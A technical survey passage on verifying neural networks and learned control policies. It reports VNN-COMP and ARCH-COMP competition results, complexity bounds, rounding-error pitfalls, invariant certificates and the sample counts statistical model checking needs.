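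Katz and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu set of networks in *Reluplex*. According to Kaulen and colleagues, those checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Better algorithms explain only part of the speedup, because hardware has also improved since 2017.

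The LinearizeNN controller steers an aircraft using camera images. For verification, a second network generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for the surroundings. The two networks together form a single network, so the verifier searches over four inputs instead of all possible images. This makes the query easy, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

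The drone benchmark makes a similar simplification by replacing the drone's physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, so a proof applies to the imitation. For safety certificates, the network being verified also includes the system's dynamics and its controller, and each query covers the whole bounded state space.

The number of inputs explains these results better than the number of weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 430 queries in the seven benchmarks, out of 25, that have at most six inputs. In one of these seven, the networks generate and analyse road images and have up to 68 million weights.

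Another benchmark includes policies that choose the picture quality for streaming video, and networks for databases. The networks in this benchmark have up to 308 inputs and 37 million weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 queries, while NeuralSAT solved 62% and PyRAT 21%.

### Image classifiers

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 124 queries in the regular track, all from image classifiers. The table also includes image benchmarks from the extended track, which fewer than half of the participants voted for.

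| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16: photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% | – | 78% |
| MetaRoom: indoor camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 96% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet: photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88% | 77% | 52% |
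| CORA: digits and photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100: photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 65% | 56% | 43% |
| ViT: photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 63% | 34% | 42% |

The network with the most weights was among the easiest to verify, and the smallest networks were the hardest. Some of the VGGNet16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The ViT networks are vision transformers, which process an image by weighing its parts against each other. This involves nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

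Three of these benchmarks exclude easy queries by design. CIFAR-100 leaves out images for which simple bound propagation gives a proof, and TinyImageNet uses a similar filter. ViT leaves out such images and also those for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. The success rate for randomly chosen images would therefore be higher.

A fourth tool, NNV, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved, but other tools found counterexamples to 19 of these if one allows for tiny rounding errors. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains why it reported so many proofs.

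The CORA benchmark shows how little "solved" can say about robustness. α,β-CROWN proved only 22 of its 180 properties and found counterexamples to 131.

### Deliberately difficult networks

Two benchmarks test the theory more directly. Relusplitter takes an existing query and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. One way to do this is to replace a unit whose value z always lies between 1 and 3 with

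z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This turns one unit that is certainly active into two undecided ones. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the benchmark's 220 queries, and PyRAT solved 35%. The 220 include the original queries, some of which may already have been hard.

The other benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses the construction from the NP-hardness proof to translate random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses into networks with one hidden layer. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA (a zonotope tool, not the benchmark above) solved all 100 queries. PyRAT found all 50 satisfying assignments but proved only 9 of the other 50 formulas unsatisfiable.

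At the sizes tested, networks built from logical formulas were easier for the best tools to verify than networks that classify ordinary photographs. This does not contradict the theorem, because the formula instances are small by the standards of SAT solvers.

### The 2026 competition

The next edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries.

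| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck is new, and its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines the known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, exact optimisation and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

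Rankings compare the tools with each other, so they don't show how well the tools handle difficult queries. But the choice of benchmarks gives some evidence of broader capabilities. Seven benchmarks, including ViT, VGGNet16, Relusplitter and the stability of a drone, moved from the extended to the regular track, so at least half of the participants must have voted for each. The time limits for ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100 and ViT stayed about the same.

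Three of the new benchmarks concern control, each with 50 queries. One covers an adaptive cruise control with nonlinear constraints, and the other two cover variants of the ACAS Xu problem. They use a new version of the competition's specification language, which can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. Developers can now check directly whether, for example, an output always rises when an input rises. Previously, they had to build such comparisons into the network itself.

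### Training networks that are easier to verify

Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In interval bound training, the program computes the range of outputs over a small box around each training example. It then penalises the network if the worst output in this range is wrong. This encourages weights that give tight bounds.

Interval training also penalizes networks that behave correctly but have loose bounds. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always gives 0, but interval training treats it as if it could give 1. Training therefore avoids some functions that would fit the data well, and accuracy on ordinary inputs tends to fall.

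The two ViT networks give an idea of the accuracy of networks built for verification. They classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Largest change to a colour value in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval penalty | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Both networks were trained mainly on images altered to make them misclassify. The one with the interval penalty is slightly more accurate, but it also has an additional layer and was trained with smaller alterations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly, which is more than 30 percentage points better than the ViT networks. The ViT networks are also unusually small and have simplified layers, so the training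 method accounts for only part of this gap.

Such training does not guarantee that verification will succeed. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with linear bounds, but α,β-CROWN left 35% of the selected queries unsolved. In 2026, the competition added a benchmark called "challenging certified training", with six networks and an average limit of six minutes per query.

For controllers with few inputs, training and verification can work together more closely. cersyve first trains a safety certificate, then fine-tunes it using the verifier's results. For each task, the benchmark includes the certificates from before and after fine-tuning. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 certificates correct and found counterexamples to the other six, as one would expect if fine-tuning had repaired every faulty certificate.

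### Do the benchmarks represent real problems?

Tool developers have considerable influence on VNN-COMP. Participants vote on the benchmarks, according to the competition's website, and several organisers develop competing tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025. Developers may prefer problems that suit their own methods.

But the same team also proposed CIFAR-100 and ViT, the two benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN solved the smallest share of queries. The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which tries a standard attack and then bound propagation without splitting. Ladner and colleagues say it is meant partly to expose benchmarks that have become too easy. A bias towards problems that the tools can at least read and process is harder to rule out.

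A more serious concern is that some of the proofs cover very little. In the ViT benchmark, each colour value may change by only 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by as little as 0.01 millimetres in either direction. At that size, covering a one-metre straight line would take 50,000 queries, and covering a cubic metre would take 50,000 cubed.

A proof for one image also does not cover the next. An agent with a camera might receive 30 images per second, while a single query can take more than a minute. The objection is therefore largely correct for policies that read camera images. The competition shows that tools can verify small neighbourhoods of selected images, but not that they can verify the policy's behaviour in general.

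It is much weaker for controllers with few inputs. The cersyve queries cover every state within the given limits, and the ACAS Xu queries cover large parts of the input space. These proofs cover the network's decisions across a whole range of situations, but the consequences of many decisions in a row are a separate question.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the rounded network that actually runs. Take

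y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.5 and 1. With exact arithmetic, y equals x, so it is never below 0.5. But standard 32-bit numbers cannot represent any value between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and returns y = 0.

Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, so their rounding errors are usually tiny, but these errors matter when an output is very close to the limit. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because rounding depends on the hardware. They therefore scored the 2025 results twice, once with exact limits and once with a tolerance of 0.000001.

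The tolerance increased the number of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. The additional errors of NeuralSAT (12) and CORA (18) were all claims to have proved properties in SoundnessBench, where every property is false by design and the counterexamples are hard to find. The benchmark's designers consider such claims a likely sign of a bug, so rounding is probably not the only cause.

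If a network's output stays just below the limit, one tool can correctly prove the property while another reports a "counterexample" that counts only because of the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 to prevent this. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying borderline cases still depends on one particular program for running the network.

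Verifiers can deal with rounding by slightly widening every bound. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor, and its developers describe the results as sound for floating-point numbers. Verifiers can also prove a stronger property that includes a safety margin. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.0001, it is enough to prove that the exact output stays at least 0.0001 away from the forbidden region. This works on any computer for which the error estimate holds, but the verifier's own calculations must also be reliable.

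Errors in the software are harder to exclude. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the verifier Marabou gave wrong answers for vision transformers. Marabou had passed the problem to a commercial optimisation program, which reported that no solution existed although counterexamples were expected.

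One remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof would list the splits and give a short calculation for each final part. The proof can be extremely long, because the number of parts can grow exponentially, but users no longer have to trust the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

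## What changes when the network acts in a loop with its environment?

The proofs about collision avoidance networks cover one advisory at a time, but whether two aircraft keep their distance depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the pilot responds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the term step-wise verification for questions about a single decision. An ordinary network verifier can answer these questions without a model of the environment, but step-wise verification only detects actions that are recognisably unsafe in the state where the agent takes them.

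Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 30 metres before an obstacle, it crashes even if every decision from then on is correct, because the mistake was to keep driving earlier, when that looked harmless.

### How errors grow from step to step

Let N be the policy and let f give the next state. One step of the closed loop is F(s) = f(s, N(s)), and k steps apply F k times. For a ReLU network and linear dynamics, a verifier can chain k copies together and treat them as a single network. Over 20 steps, a controller with 300 units becomes a network with 6,000 units, so the number of conceivable patterns of active and inactive units rises from 2^300 to 2^6000. With nonlinear dynamics, such as a pendulum's, the problem is no longer a linear program even after the pattern is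 fixed.

Most tools therefore work step by step. They compute a region that contains every state the system can be in after one step, and use it as the starting region for the next. This is sound, but any overestimate becomes part of the next input.

For example, let the next state be x + u, where the policy chooses

u = 1/2 · ReLU(−x) − 1/2 · ReLU(x).

This equals −x/2, so every step halves x. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic finds that u lies between −1/2 and 1/2, adds this to the range of x and gets −3/2 to 3/2, because it ignores that u is negative whenever x is positive. Linear bounds keep track of this connection. If x lies between −r and r, they put the next state between −3r/4 and 3r/4. The table shows how far x can be from 0 according to each method:

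| Step | True value | Linear bounds | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.42 | 3.38 |

If x must stay below 2, interval arithmetic can no longer prove this after two steps. After 20 steps, its upper bound on x is about 3,300, while the true value is below one millionth.

Boxes cause a further problem when there are several variables. If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees in each step, the true region keeps its size, but enclosing the rotated box in a new upright box makes it 1.41 times as wide. After 20 steps the box is about 1,000 times too wide. Closed-loop tools therefore use shapes that preserve relations between variables, such as zonotopes or Taylor models (a polynomial plus an error interval). They can also split the starting region and follow each part separately.

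### From NP-complete to undecidable

Bournez and colleagues determine how the worst case depends on the number of steps. They study a ReLU network N with at most four units per layer that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones, which become its next input. A policy in a loop can produce the same behaviour if the environment adds the action to the state x, because a policy that outputs N(x) − x then makes the next state N(x).

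The question is whether some starting point in a given region leads to a target region within T steps.

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T written in unary, as T strokes | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

If the number of steps is written in unary, the input is at least as long as that number, so the network with all its copies written out still has polynomial size. In binary, ten digits are enough for 1,000 steps and each further digit doubles the range, so the written-out network can be exponentially larger than the input. The result in the second row rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP, since NEXPTIME is provably larger than P.

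The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, using the encoding with base-4 digits 1 and 3 described earlier. The first of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position. The second holds the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape. The third is scratch space, and the fourth is the flag for invalid digits. For instance, if the first number starts at 1/8 (0.02 in base 4), the flag rises to 1/2 in the first round and can never fall, so this starting point cannot produce a false "yes".

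A single starting number can have exponentially many digits, so it can encode an exponentially long proof for the machine to check. This accounts for the N, for nondeterministic, in NEXPTIME. Without a limit on steps, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting point. Estimating the lowest output during the run to within less than 1/4 is just as hard.

Undecidability for the recurrent policies discussed earlier required the policies to have unlimited memory. Here the policy has no memory, and the environment's real-valued state stores the Turing machine's tape instead.

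Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues had reached related conclusions for what they call neural agent-environment systems. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), they prove that reachability is undecidable for agents with ReLU networks when the environment can respond in several ways. The problem is decidable but PSPACE-hard for properties that cover a limited number of steps. A 2019 paper by Akintunde, Kevorchian, Lomuscio and Pirovano deals with recurrent networks, which it converts into ordinary ones by making a copy of the network for each step.

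### Why trained controllers behave differently

The Turing machine construction depends on exact numbers. The network moves to the next digit by multiplying a number by 4, which also multiplies any error by 4. An error of ε grows to about 4^k · ε after k moves. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so after about 26 moves no digit of the original number is left.

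Controllers are usually meant to do the opposite and bring different starting states to the same goal. In the example above, each step halves the difference between two starting points, so small errors shrink. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks which never increase distances avoid the two harder rows of the table, but they have not proved it. They also say that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

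However, some realistic loops do not shrink the distance between states. For example, a policy may pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a neighbouring one, which moves the two states apart. A region that contains both states soon covers the obstacle too, unless the verification tool splits the region.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results from a yearly competition that tests tools on such loops. It covers four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The benchmark networks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Several use sigmoid or tanh. Isac and colleagues explain that no exact algorithm is known for these functions, but the four tools only need bounds.

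The table below shows a selection. The times are for proofs and are given in seconds. "Open" means that the tool reached no verdict for the full starting region, and a dash means that Sasaki and colleagues give no value.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
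| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | open |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | open |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | – | 20 | open | 67 | 825 |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 20 | violation | violation | violation |
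| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | open | – | open |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 500 | open | open | – |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. CORA solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 variables, in half a minute, but no tool solved the docking problem, which has only four. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour for the quadrotor because it split the starting region into 1,024 parts.

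Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that rises with the distance from the target. The margin is also thin. At the nearest starting position, the spacecraft's highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate looks like a violation. JuliaReach did prove safety for starting velocities half as large.

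The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume.

In the navigation task, CORA verified a controller trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than one trained on individual states.

The VerticalCAS benchmark tests collision avoidance networks in a loop with their environment. An aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below it, and every second one of nine networks issues an advisory. The pilot may respond with up to three accelerations, which gives up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The verification tools considered only fixed rules for choosing the acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the aircraft stays safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per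 second. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together, the tools proved safety only for 19.5 feet per second and found violations for 22.5 and above.

The verification result can depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. In most of these systems the controller holds its action constant between updates, but immrax models it as reacting continuously. For the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because the tools analyzed different systems.

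*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks as the previous year and added a fifth tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found the outcomes essentially unchanged for the four returning tools. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes, but CORA's time for the standard navigation controller fell only from 423 to 412 seconds.

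Many of the proofs also cover only a small range of starting states. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six variables may vary by only 0.01 at the start. Covering a range of 1 in every variable would take 100^6, or a trillion, regions of that size. The quadrotor's range is more useful, since its position and velocity may each start up to 0.4 from zero in every direction.

### Bounding the probability of failure

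The ARCH systems involve no probabilities. When the policy or the environment is random, a verifier has to combine the analysis of the network with probabilistic model checking. This is the approach of Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy chooses among finitely many actions at random, the environment then responds deterministically, and the state consists of real numbers. They compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps:

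1. Cover the starting states with a region whose sides have fixed directions.
2. Split the region into parts within which the network's action probabilities vary little.
3. For each part and each action, find a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network chooses that action. This is an optimisation problem over the whole network.
4. Compute a new region that contains every state to which the action can lead from that part.
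5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the new regions until k steps are complete.
6. Solve the resulting interval MDP, an MDP that gives a range for each probability. Assume that the least favourable part and the least favourable probabilities always apply.

For example, suppose a driving policy brakes with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in one part and otherwise coasts. If coasting leads to failure and braking leads to a region with failure probability at most 0.05, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.335. Splitting the part might give braking probabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 in one half and 0.8 to 0.9 in the other, which would lower the bound for the second half to 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.24.

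The amount of work depends on both state explosion and the hardness of analysing the neural network. With four parts per region and three actions, each region requires 24 probability bounds and can have 12 successors. Six steps could then require about 6.5 million bounds, each of which is a hard optimisation problem in the worst case. Bacci and Parker sample the network's behaviour to choose the splits, so they split mainly where the probabilities vary. They report verifying policies for several reinforcement learning benchmarks, trading precision against computing time.

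In an earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker consider policies that choose a single action in each state but may fail to carry it out. Their branch-and-bound search splits each region until the network either always or never chooses a given action in each part, or the parts reach a minimum size.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a method that divides the input space of a collision avoidance network into cells and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. The method then computes the highest probability of reaching a dangerous cell under any of these advisories. With four continuous inputs, dividing each into 50 intervals would give 6.25 million cells for each previous advisory.

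### Grouping states by predicates

Another method groups states by yes/no statements about them, called predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues apply this to neural policies. Policy predicate abstraction works as follows:

1. Choose the predicates. Each consistent combination of answers is an abstract state.
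2. Start with the abstract states that contain a possible starting state.
3. For an abstract state A, an action and an abstract state B, ask whether A contains some state in which the network chooses that action and the action leads to B. If so, add B to the reachable abstract states.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing new appears. If no reachable abstract state is unsafe, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

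Consider a robot with a battery charge b between 0 and 100. Working uses 10 units, and charging restores the charge to 100. The robot fails if b falls below 0. The predicates "b < 0" and "b < 10" give three abstract states: enough charge, low charge and failure. Working can cause failure only from low charge, so we need only one network query, which checks whether the policy chooses to work at any b from 0 to just under 10. If it never does, the robot never fails. An analysis that ignores the policy would have to report a possible failure, because some policies choose to work at low charge.

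The method can give false alarms. Suppose the policy charges at b = 0 but works at b = 5. If the robot starts at 100, its charge is always a multiple of 10, so it never reaches 5. The abstraction doesn't include this fact, so the method reports a failure unless somebody adds a predicate that captures it.

The number of queries can grow very quickly. Ten independent predicates give 1,024 abstract states, so with four actions there are about 4.2 million combinations of a starting abstract state A, an action and a next abstract state B. A program can skip combinations where A is unreachable or where the action cannot lead from A to B under any policy. Each remaining combination requires a query that involves the network.

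Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on planning problems to which they added unsafe conditions and actions with uncertain outcomes. It outperformed predicate abstraction without the policy and was more widely applicable than listing states one by one or searching a limited number of steps. According to the review, users must supply the predicates, and most of the optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

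### Proofs that cover every step at once

In the battery example, one query about a single decision proves safety for an unlimited time. This works because the states with b ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant, a set I with three properties:

- Every starting state is in I.
- No unsafe state is in I.
- From every state in I, one step of the closed loop leads to a state in I.

If all three hold, the system can never leave I and so never becomes unsafe. The verifier only has to analyse one copy of the network, and errors don't accumulate. In the halving example, let I be the interval from −1 to 1. The linear bounds place the next state between −0.75 and 0.75. This range is 50% too wide, but it is still inside I, so x stays in I forever.

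A barrier certificate describes such a set through a function B. B must be at most 0 on the starting states and positive on the unsafe states, and whenever B(s) ≤ 0, the next state F(s) must satisfy B(F(s)) ≤ 0. B can be a polynomial or a neural network. If it is a neural network, one usually trains it on sampled states and then uses a verifier to search for states that violate a condition. Any violation becomes new training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none.

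Checking the last condition requires a larger query than checking a single decision. The query contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of B, and it covers all of I instead of a small neighbourhood. The cersyve queries described earlier are of this kind.

Finding a certificate is the harder part. A safe set need not be an invariant. For a car approaching an obstacle, the set of states with positive distance includes some where the car is too close and too fast to stop. An invariant must relate distance to speed, for example by requiring the distance to exceed the stopping distance, and the policy must brake in time. In a system with many variables, the right relation may be unknown. A failed search does not show that the policy is unsafe. Because it is undecidable whether a system stays safe over an unlimited number of steps, no method can find a certificate for every safe system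 and also detect every unsafe one.

Invariants also help verify recurrent networks. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) mentions a method that infers an invariant for such a network, which reduces verifying it to verifying an ordinary network. The method doesn't need a separate copy of the network for every step.

For random systems, a certificate can bound the probability of failure. Suppose B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value does not increase from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is then at most B(s). For example, let a robot be n metres from an edge, and let each step take it one metre away with probability 2/3 and one metre closer with probability 1/3. The function B(n) = (1/2)^n equals 1 at the edge, and its expected value after a step is

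2/3 · (1/2)^(n+1) + 1/3 · (1/2)^(n−1) = (1/2)^n.

A robot that starts ten metres away therefore falls with probability at most 1/1,024, even if it moves forever and there is no limit to how far it can go.

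## Can sampling get around the barriers?

The methods described so far analyse the environment, the network or both. Statistical model checking only runs them. A program simulates a fixed policy n times and uses the fraction of runs that fail, p̂, as an estimate of the true failure probability p. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also bounds the error of a distilled model,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²).

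To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to choose

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence means ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, so n is about 38,000. This number does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network. Partial observability does not matter either, because the simulator tracks the hidden state and passes only the observations to the policy. If a run has 100 steps, 38,000 runs take 3.8 million passes through the network, which is a small job for a graphics processor even with a million weights.

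This does not contradict the hardness theorems, whose instances depend on extremely long runs or on differences too small for sampling to detect.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes deep statistical model checking, a version for neural policies in which the simulator queries the network for an action at every step. The method treats the network as a black box but needs an executable model of the environment. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that statistical model checkers easily beat exhaustive ones in competitions that accept statistical answers.

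Budde and colleagues also warn that many tools overstate the confidence of their results. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the proportion observed in n runs. If the true failure probability is 0.001 and n is 100, about 90% of experiments will have no failures. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true value. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is also unsound. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and needs about 27,000 runs where Hoeffding's inequality needs 38,000.

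To estimate an average reward when rewards lie between a and b, *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) multiplies the number of runs required by Hoeffding's inequality by (b − a)². Without a limit on rewards, a sample can be useless. For example, a lottery that pays a billion with probability one in a billion has an average payout of 1, but a million draws will almost certainly all pay nothing.

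### The price of ruling out rare failures

Often the aim is to show that failures are rarer than some limit ε, without estimating their exact probability. If the failure probability is ε or more, n runs are all free of failures with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. This is much cheaper than estimating the probability to within ε:

| ε | Estimate to within ε, 95% | Same, 99.9% | Failure-free runs to rule out ε, 95% | Same, 99.9% |
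|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 3.8 million | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.000001 | 1.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes ten seconds to simulate, that is almost a year on one processor, or about eight hours on a thousand.

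The policy also has to be considerably safer than the limit to pass. One that fails once in ten million runs still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million. A test that allows one failure needs 4.7 million runs, and the tester has to choose this number in advance.

### Making failures more frequent

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that failures happen more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a robot fails only if three independent faults occur in the same run, each with probability 0.01. The failure probability is one in a million, and estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs.

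If the simulator instead produces each fault with probability 1/2, one run in eight fails, and each failure counts with weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The expected result is still 1/8 · 0.000008, or one in a million, but about 700 runs now give the same precision.

Splitting leaves the simulator unchanged and copies the runs that get closer to a failure. Suppose a car's distance to an obstacle can shrink through six levels before a crash. The program saves the runs that reach the first level, restarts many copies from there, and does the same at every level. It then estimates the crash probability by multiplying the fractions of runs that reached each level from the one before. If all six fractions are 1/10, the estimate is one in a million. With 5,400 partial runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, the standard error is again about 10% of the estimate.

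Both methods depend on knowing roughly how failures come about. Suppose the robot's network also misreads a certain glare, which occurs in a run with probability 0.00001 and always causes a failure. The modified simulator makes faults more likely but not glare, so there is a 99.3% chance that 700 runs contain no glare. The estimate then stays near one in a million, although the true probability is eleven times higher, and the error can't be detected from the data.

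*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) stresses that the modified simulator often has to cover several separate kinds of failure. This is harder when the agent is a neural policy rather than a simple controller, because a network can go wrong on isolated inputs that no designer anticipated. Splitting also doesn't work for such failures if the run shows no sign of trouble until the final step.

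Long runs are a further problem for importance sampling because the weights of all steps multiply. If the average squared weight is 1.1 in each of 100 independent steps, it is about 13,800 for the whole run, and the variance can grow with it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a method that aims to limit this growth by learning which disturbances to favour in each state. For a pendulum, the method learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning.

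### What the guarantee assumes

The sampled runs must follow the same distribution as runs in deployment. If the simulator and the real system differ by a total variation distance of 0.001 over a whole run, the mismatch shifts an estimated failure probability of 5% by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it weakens an upper bound of one in a million to about one in a thousand. The simulator's accuracy limits how rare a failure one can rule out, no matter how many runs one samples.

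Sampling also requires each run to end. If runs stopped after 1,000 steps, the earlier chain that reaches its target with probability 10^−7 per step would almost never reach it. For a property without a step limit, the simulator must recognise when a run can no longer reach the target. Budde and colleagues explain that in general this requires storing the visited states, which may include every state in the model. In most benchmark models, however, every dead end is a single state, which the simulator can recognise easily.

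A simulator cannot model an opponent or an unknown user just by choosing actions at random, because it may miss a failure that an attacker would choose every time. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a pilot can respond in up to 59,049 ways over ten steps. If exactly one of them leads to a collision and the simulator chooses uniformly, 38,000 runs have a 53% chance of missing it.

Finally, the policy must stay the same. Anyone who tests 100 policies and keeps the one with the best result has to allow for the chance that its result was lucky. Dividing δ by 100 is enough, and raises the number of runs per policy only from 38,000 to about 61,000.

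### Why the best policy cannot be sampled

The same correction would work for all 10^120 deterministic controllers in the earlier example with eight memory values. Each would need only about 1.4 million runs, because the number of runs per controller grows logarithmically with the number of controllers. But the program would still have to simulate every controller.

Letting the simulator choose actions at random does not help. For example, a lock might have a 30-digit binary code and give no feedback until all the digits are entered. The policy that enters the correct code opens the lock with probability 1. But a million random attempts have only a 0.1% chance of finding that code, so the estimated maximum probability of opening the lock would almost certainly be 0. Choosing the attempts more cleverly does not help much either, because each failed attempt rules out only one of about a billion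 codes.

If the lock shows after every digit whether it was right, the program can learn the code within 31 attempts. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this kind of feedback in fully observable MDPs. Its algorithm keeps a confidence bound for each state-action pair and tries the action with the highest upper bound. But the number of pairs grows with the number of states, so state explosion is still a problem.

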